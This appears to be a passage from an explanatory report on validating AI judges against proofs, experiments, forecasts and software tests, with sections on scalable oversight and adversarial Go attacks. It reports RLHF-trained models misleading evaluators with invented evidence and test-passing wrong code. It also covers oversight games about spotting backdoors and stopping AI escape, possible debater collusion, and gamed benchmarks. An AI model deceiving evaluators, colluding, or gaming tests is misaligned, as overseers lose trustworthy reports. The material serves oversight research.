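| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up below chance. They kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on reading answers and spending slightly longer on programs after the training than before. The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote tangled, incorrect programs that still passed the few tests the evaluators thought to run.

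The major bugs that Chandna and colleagues found were in the reading task. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the stories, so training could only teach the model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. With the full stories, a newer model and a few other fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, and they didn't repeat the human evaluations.

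*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the same review, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it. But a hurried person can at least look up one quotation, which this reward model couldn't do. The human results still show how badly people can misjudge outputs that training has made more convincing, but not that training has this effect when the model has enough information to be right.

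### Testing assistance against experts

To find out whether assistance works, a researcher needs better labels than the ones it produces. The usual design is *sandwiching*, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a task that experts can do and non-experts can't do reliably, and a model that is useful but makes mistakes.
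2. Non-experts work with the model, without consulting the experts.
3. The researcher compares their answers with the experts'.

In Bowman and colleagues' question-answering experiments, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant substantially outperformed both the assistant alone and people without it.

When no expert can do the task, nobody can carry out the third step. A good result on medical questions, for example, would then support using the method on an unsolved research problem only if it still works when the model is far more capable than any human. Researchers can get some evidence on this by widening the gap in ability between overseer and model on tasks with known outcomes and measuring how quickly oversight gets worse.

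Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with AI models in both roles. They gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena. The lines let them estimate how oversight would go if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's:

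| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates can be applied to oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so more stages aren't always better. Suppose each overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the final opponent is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. In one stage, the overseer has a 50% chance of success. With two stages of 200 points each, the chance is 76% at each stage and 58% for both. With four stages, the overall chance falls to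 52%. Without the initial advantage, one stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages only 6%.

A judge can win a single debate half the time by guessing, so Debate's lead over the other games is less impressive than it looks. Success also depended heavily on the game. In debates, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters didn't get much better at fooling them, but in Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Nobody knows which of these games is most like checking an unsolved research problem.

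The models date from early 2025 or before, and no people took part, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a person would do with a current critic. The debate estimate also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that more advanced models might work together to deceive the judge.

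## Checking scores against proofs, experiments and later events

For some outputs, a developer can get a trusted label without relying on anyone's opinion of their quality. A program can check a proof, a laboratory can test a molecule, and a developer can wait to see whether a predicted event happens. In a debate or an AI-assisted review, by contrast, a person gives the verdict and can be persuaded of something false. People still have to decide whether a proof check, experiment or later event measures what the score is meant to measure, and errors in these methods usually come from that decision.

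### How a program checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof as code. One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. If a and b are even, there are whole numbers k and m with a = 2k and b = 2m, so a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is twice a whole number. In Lean, each step needs a justification, such as the definition of "even", the substitution of equals for equals, or the distributive law. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

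Lean's kernel has only a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. The AI model that wrote the proof can be completely unreliable, because the kernel will reject any wrong steps. A writer could still cheat by leaving a placeholder in place of a step or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Lean has a command that reveals placeholders and lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An ordinary theorem depends on at most three standard axioms.

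People therefore don't need to follow the argument, and sometimes they couldn't. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a page on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take more than a year and a half.

Most of the time needed to check a proof by computer goes into writing the formal version. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify by hand. Claude took 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

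The resulting labels are one-sided, because a theorem is true if Lean accepts a proof of it, but the original argument may still be right if a model fails to write such a proof. In the earlier example of 10,000 proofs, 3,000 of which experts couldn't check, AI critics could only lower the upper limit on the true score. If a model translated 1,200 of those 3,000 into proofs that Lean accepted, the lower limit would rise from 63% to 75%.

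Checking scores against Lean results assumes that each formal version follows the original argument. A model may fill a gap in the argument while translating it, and Lean would then confirm the theorem but not the proof that the developer wanted to score.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement matches the one in the paper. The lecture gives an example meant to state that prime numbers above 2 are odd. Its formal version states that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts a proof of this because no prime equals 4, and anything follows from an impossible assumption.

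Real mistakes are harder to spot, especially when a theorem depends on many definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state. The theorem VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved in November 2026, takes more. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, is like the determinant but without the alternating minus signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. Anthropic's paper shows that calculating the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that grows at least as fast as:

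2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0

Any polynomial nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k log n for every fixed k, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

To state this in Lean, someone has to define what counts as a calculation. The intended definition lets a calculation reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the file allowed each result to be used only once, Lean would be checking a weaker theorem, but the result of the check would look the same. The number system matters too. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. Anthropic's theorem also covers those systems, so it needs a different polynomial for them.

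*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's formal proof has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines and appeared less than four hours later. A mathematician can confirm what either one proves by reading only the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are a tiny part of the whole. If the two companies wrote their definitions separately, they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

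An earlier result shows what such a reading can find. In October 2026, both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain logic puzzles with n on-off switches can't be solved much faster than by trying all 2ⁿ settings. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the papers with the Lean files. OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof give different running times:

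paper: 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Lean: 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n)

The second is slower, but in both cases the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of n, so both refute the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. The Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. By 6 November, a volunteer using Claude agents had reported checks that connect the two, although some connecting steps were still in prose.

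The Lean kernel can't compare Anthropic's Lean proof with its paper, and Anthropic used AI models as judges for this one step. However, it keeps the file with the statement short so that people can read it themselves.

A faithful statement can also be the wrong thing to reward. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The theorem is a major result about computation, but a developer who wants faster software should give the algorithm a score of zero.

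When a developer scores many proofs automatically, errors in the statements to be proved cause errors in the scores. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. Their programs reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of which a machine could certify, for example by finding a counterexample to the statement. A model can earn an undeserved mark by proving a statement with impossible assumptions, and even a perfect model can't prove a false statement. Using corrected problems, the researchers found that the faults had raised some scores and lowered others.

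One precaution is to set the theorem statement before the model starts work. Rute (2025) describes tools that require a "challenge file" containing the theorem without its proof, which stops a model from proving something easier instead. Rute notes that the statement in the challenge file can still be wrong.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

Some mathematical results need no proof checker because anyone patient can do the sums. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. It says that if a certain determinant, made from the map's derivatives, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map can be reversed by another polynomial map. In particular, two different points can never land in the same place. In July 2026, a mathematician working with Claude Fable announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule:

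F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −1.5 + 4.875 − 3.375 = 0, and the third is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The only other thing to check is that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes more algebra but is routine.

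Finding the map was much harder. Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed, because about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once and there are far fewer coefficients to choose. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement.

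This is the sudoku case from the first section. It depends on the form of the claim, because a single example can refute a statement about every map but can't prove it. VP ≠ VNP is a claim about every possible way of calculating the permanent, so a single example couldn't have proved it either.

### Laboratory results

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed proteins to bind five chosen targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News.

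The experiment shows whether a protein binds to its target under the conditions of the test. People still have to choose how strong the signal must be to count as binding, and judge whether the protein would do anything useful in a body. A good design may also fail the test because the laboratory made the protein badly. Making and testing a round of proteins typically takes weeks, while an automated judge produces a score in seconds.

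Such results can also grade a judge. Suppose a laboratory is about to test 200 designs, and the developer first stores an AI judge's prediction for each. If 22 of the designs bind, the results might be:

| | Judge predicted binding | Judge predicted no binding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Didn't bind | 36 | 142 | 178 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The judge was right about 156 of the 200 designs, or 78%, which is less than the 89% it would have got by predicting failure every time. It would still be very useful to a laboratory with room for only 50 tests, because 28% of the designs it favoured worked, compared with 5% of the rest.

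If the laboratory had tested only the 50 designs that the judge favoured, it would not have found the 8 of 22 successes that the judge missed. When tests are expensive, the developer can test a random sample of the rejected designs and weight the results, as the section on correcting scores described. The developer also needs to store the judge's predictions before the results arrive, because a judge with access to the results isn't predicting them.

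### Forecasts after the event

Forecasts get their labels when the event happens or fails to happen. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI systems and people on questions from May to August 2026 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

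Forecast scores are objective, but a single outcome says little about a single forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% and another says 90%. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives:

| | Forecast of 70% | Forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Event doesn't happen (30% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.25 |

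The worse forecast scores better 70% of the time, so a judge that read both in advance and correctly preferred the forecast of 70% would look wrong on most questions. The developer should instead compare the average scores of the forecasts the judge preferred with those of the ones it rejected. With a difference of this size, the average gap reaches twice its standard error after about 84 independent questions.

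A large set of forecasting questions can contain far fewer independent ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which records models' forecasts before events and scores them afterwards. Its data included 72,136 yes/no questions but only 1,367 events. One event might be a basketball championship with a separate question for each team, so a single surprise would affect many of those answers together.

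The models in Prophet Arena also received current prices from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes. A model could match the market's score just by copying these prices. Yang and colleagues therefore report the market's score as a baseline and measure how much money each model would have made by betting against the market.

People have to write each question so that the outcome will be clear, and settle any disputes about the wording. They also have to wait for the outcome before they can check a judge's score for a model's prediction. That is practical for a prediction about next month's inflation but takes too long for one about 2040.

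### Software tests and the people who merge code

Software tests give labels in seconds or minutes, but someone has to write the tests, and they can pass incorrect code or fail correct code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark of AI programming, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the project's code, and a program runs tests based on the original human fix.

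Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems, had such tests. A good programmer who had never seen the original fixes could therefore unfairly lose up to 16 percentage points. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that remembered the fixes would know which name to use, so it could score higher without being more skilled.

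Code can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 changes written by AI models. METR estimates they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so this doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable code.

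The maintainers judged inconsistently. They would have accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR's estimate of one half accounts for this inconsistency.

*FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, takes the same approach, grading a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison of November 2026. This criterion is closer to what users of AI-written code care about, since a maintainer also considers whether the next person will understand the change and whether it belongs in the project. These are opinions about quality, so a score that predicts them has to be validated like any other judge's. Tests are still better evidence on the narrower question of whether the code does what they check, as long as the agent hasn't gamed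 them.

### Go programs that lose to a simple trick

The rules of Go decide who wins, so a program's win record is an objective score. By that measure, KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, is far better than any person. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

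The attacker was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo mainly by luring it into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late. People can learn the trick too. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, had used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

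Several defences worked against the attacks that researchers already knew. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against three defended programs:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the trick | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

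Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring trick.

KataGo's earlier wins were scored correctly, but they came against opponents who were trying to play well, and such opponents almost never build the positions that KataGo misjudges. A win rate describes the games in the sample and does not guarantee the result of the next one, particularly if the opponent has chosen a position because KataGo plays it badly. Leela's contradictory chess ratings, described earlier, are a milder case of the same problem.

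A judge's excellent record against experiments or proof checkers doesn't show that a new output is good once another model searches for outputs that the judge approves of. Only a label on the new output itself would show that. Lean provides such a label for each proof it accepts, so the proof can be trusted even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. A superhuman program's next move has no such label, so it can't be trusted in the same way.

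### Which outputs get a label

In rare cases, a check can cover every answer. The Equational Theories Project, which the Lean lecture describes, asked which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. Mathematicians and programs settled all 22,028,942 cases, and Lean verified them all.

A check usually covers a non-random subset of the outputs. A model can formalise a proof more easily in a field whose definitions are already in Lean's library. Yang and colleagues chose events partly for their popularity, and only from prediction markets, where questions need clear outcomes. Laboratories test designs that someone expected to work. A judge that does well on these outputs may do worse on proofs in new fields, obscure events and unusual designs.

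Training probably widens the difference, since models seem to improve faster on tasks that are easy to check, as noted in the first section. A model's record on proofs and code is therefore weaker evidence of how good its research plans or policy advice are.

A developer can estimate some of this bias by keeping a judge's old scores. Some outputs get labels within a week, while others get them after a year, when a slow experiment finishes or someone formalises a difficult proof. If the judge judged 90% of the first group correctly and 75% of the second, its accuracy on outputs that still have no label is probably nearer 75%, and could well be lower. The comparison takes very little work once the labels exist, but the developer has to store the scores, with their dates, before anyone knows which outputs will be checked.
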